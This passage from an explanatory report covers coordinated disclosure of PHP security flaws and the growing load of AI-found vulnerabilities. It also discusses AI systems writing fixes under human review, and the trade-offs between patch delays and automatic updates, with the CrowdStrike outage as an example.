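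Observers disagree about how well the institutions did. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, says the process was a model in some ways but broke down at the crucial moment. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks coordinated disclosure worked, because the embargo largely held and the largest hosts had fixes early. The ten weeks of near-silence support Whittaker, but he also credits luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Many servers were still unprotected on 30 October. Amazon had seen an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the release, so someone may have stolen the details or found a flaw independently.

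The flaw may be harder to keep secret next time, because three groups reported the same underlying problem within two weeks and attackers can use AI too. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. An embargo protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw, so a 90-day limit that once seemed strict may now be too long.

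The PHP security team is moving from consensus to majority decisions, which should make another two-year delay less likely. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds, and that the plan leaves maintainers to decide who learns of a flaw first.

| | Numbering | Severity analysis | Checking and fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
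| Slow step | MITRE staff assigning numbers | One team's analysts | Maintainers confirming reports and agreeing on repairs; operators installing them |
| Growth of the load | New entries rose about sevenfold from 2016 to 2025 | Doubled about every 3.5 years, 2020–25 | No common count; one model flagged 6,202 serious flaws in about 1,000 projects |
| Time to a remedy | About a year, from the complaints of 2016 | 26 months to a reduced service | 71 days from Calif's report to PHP's fixes; none yet for the wider flood |
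| Cost | False and uneven entries | Many flaws get no independent analysis | No more rewards at curl; websites offline; exhausted maintainers |

### Can AI write the fixes?

AI can repair some flaws quickly. In a US government contest that ended in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. The finalists' AI systems found 54 and fixed 43 without human help, taking about 45 minutes per task on average. Models have improved a great deal since then.

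A planted flaw, however, usually has a small, clear fix, while the hardest part of PHP's problem was deciding which drawback to accept. An AI model could have drafted and tested every option in 2024, which might have helped the team choose, but someone would still have had to decide whose older programs would stop working. PHP's team now uses AI to test reports and group those with the same cause, while a person decides every case and writes or reviews every fix.

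That review is slow, and it doesn't catch everything. On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete repair in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). More testing by AI might have shown that the repair was incomplete. If maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes less, they could publish sooner, but they would probably also release more incomplete fixes.

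Faster fixes also do little for a computer whose owner doesn't install them, and they can make it less safe, because a published fix shows attackers what was wrong. Suppose a company's software receives 10 security fixes a month and the company takes two months to install each one. On average, it has 20 publicly known flaws open. If AI raises the number of fixes to 40 a month, the company has 80 open, and it would have to cut the delay to two weeks to get back to 20. One update can contain many fixes, so this needn't mean four times the work, but the company would have to test and install updates more often.

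Automatic updates would remove most of that delay, as they do for Firefox. Companies hesitate to use them on important systems because a bad update spreads just as quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A company can limit the damage by updating a few machines first and the rest a day later. AI could watch the first group for problems, but it would need time to see them, and the other machines would still have the flaw while it watched.
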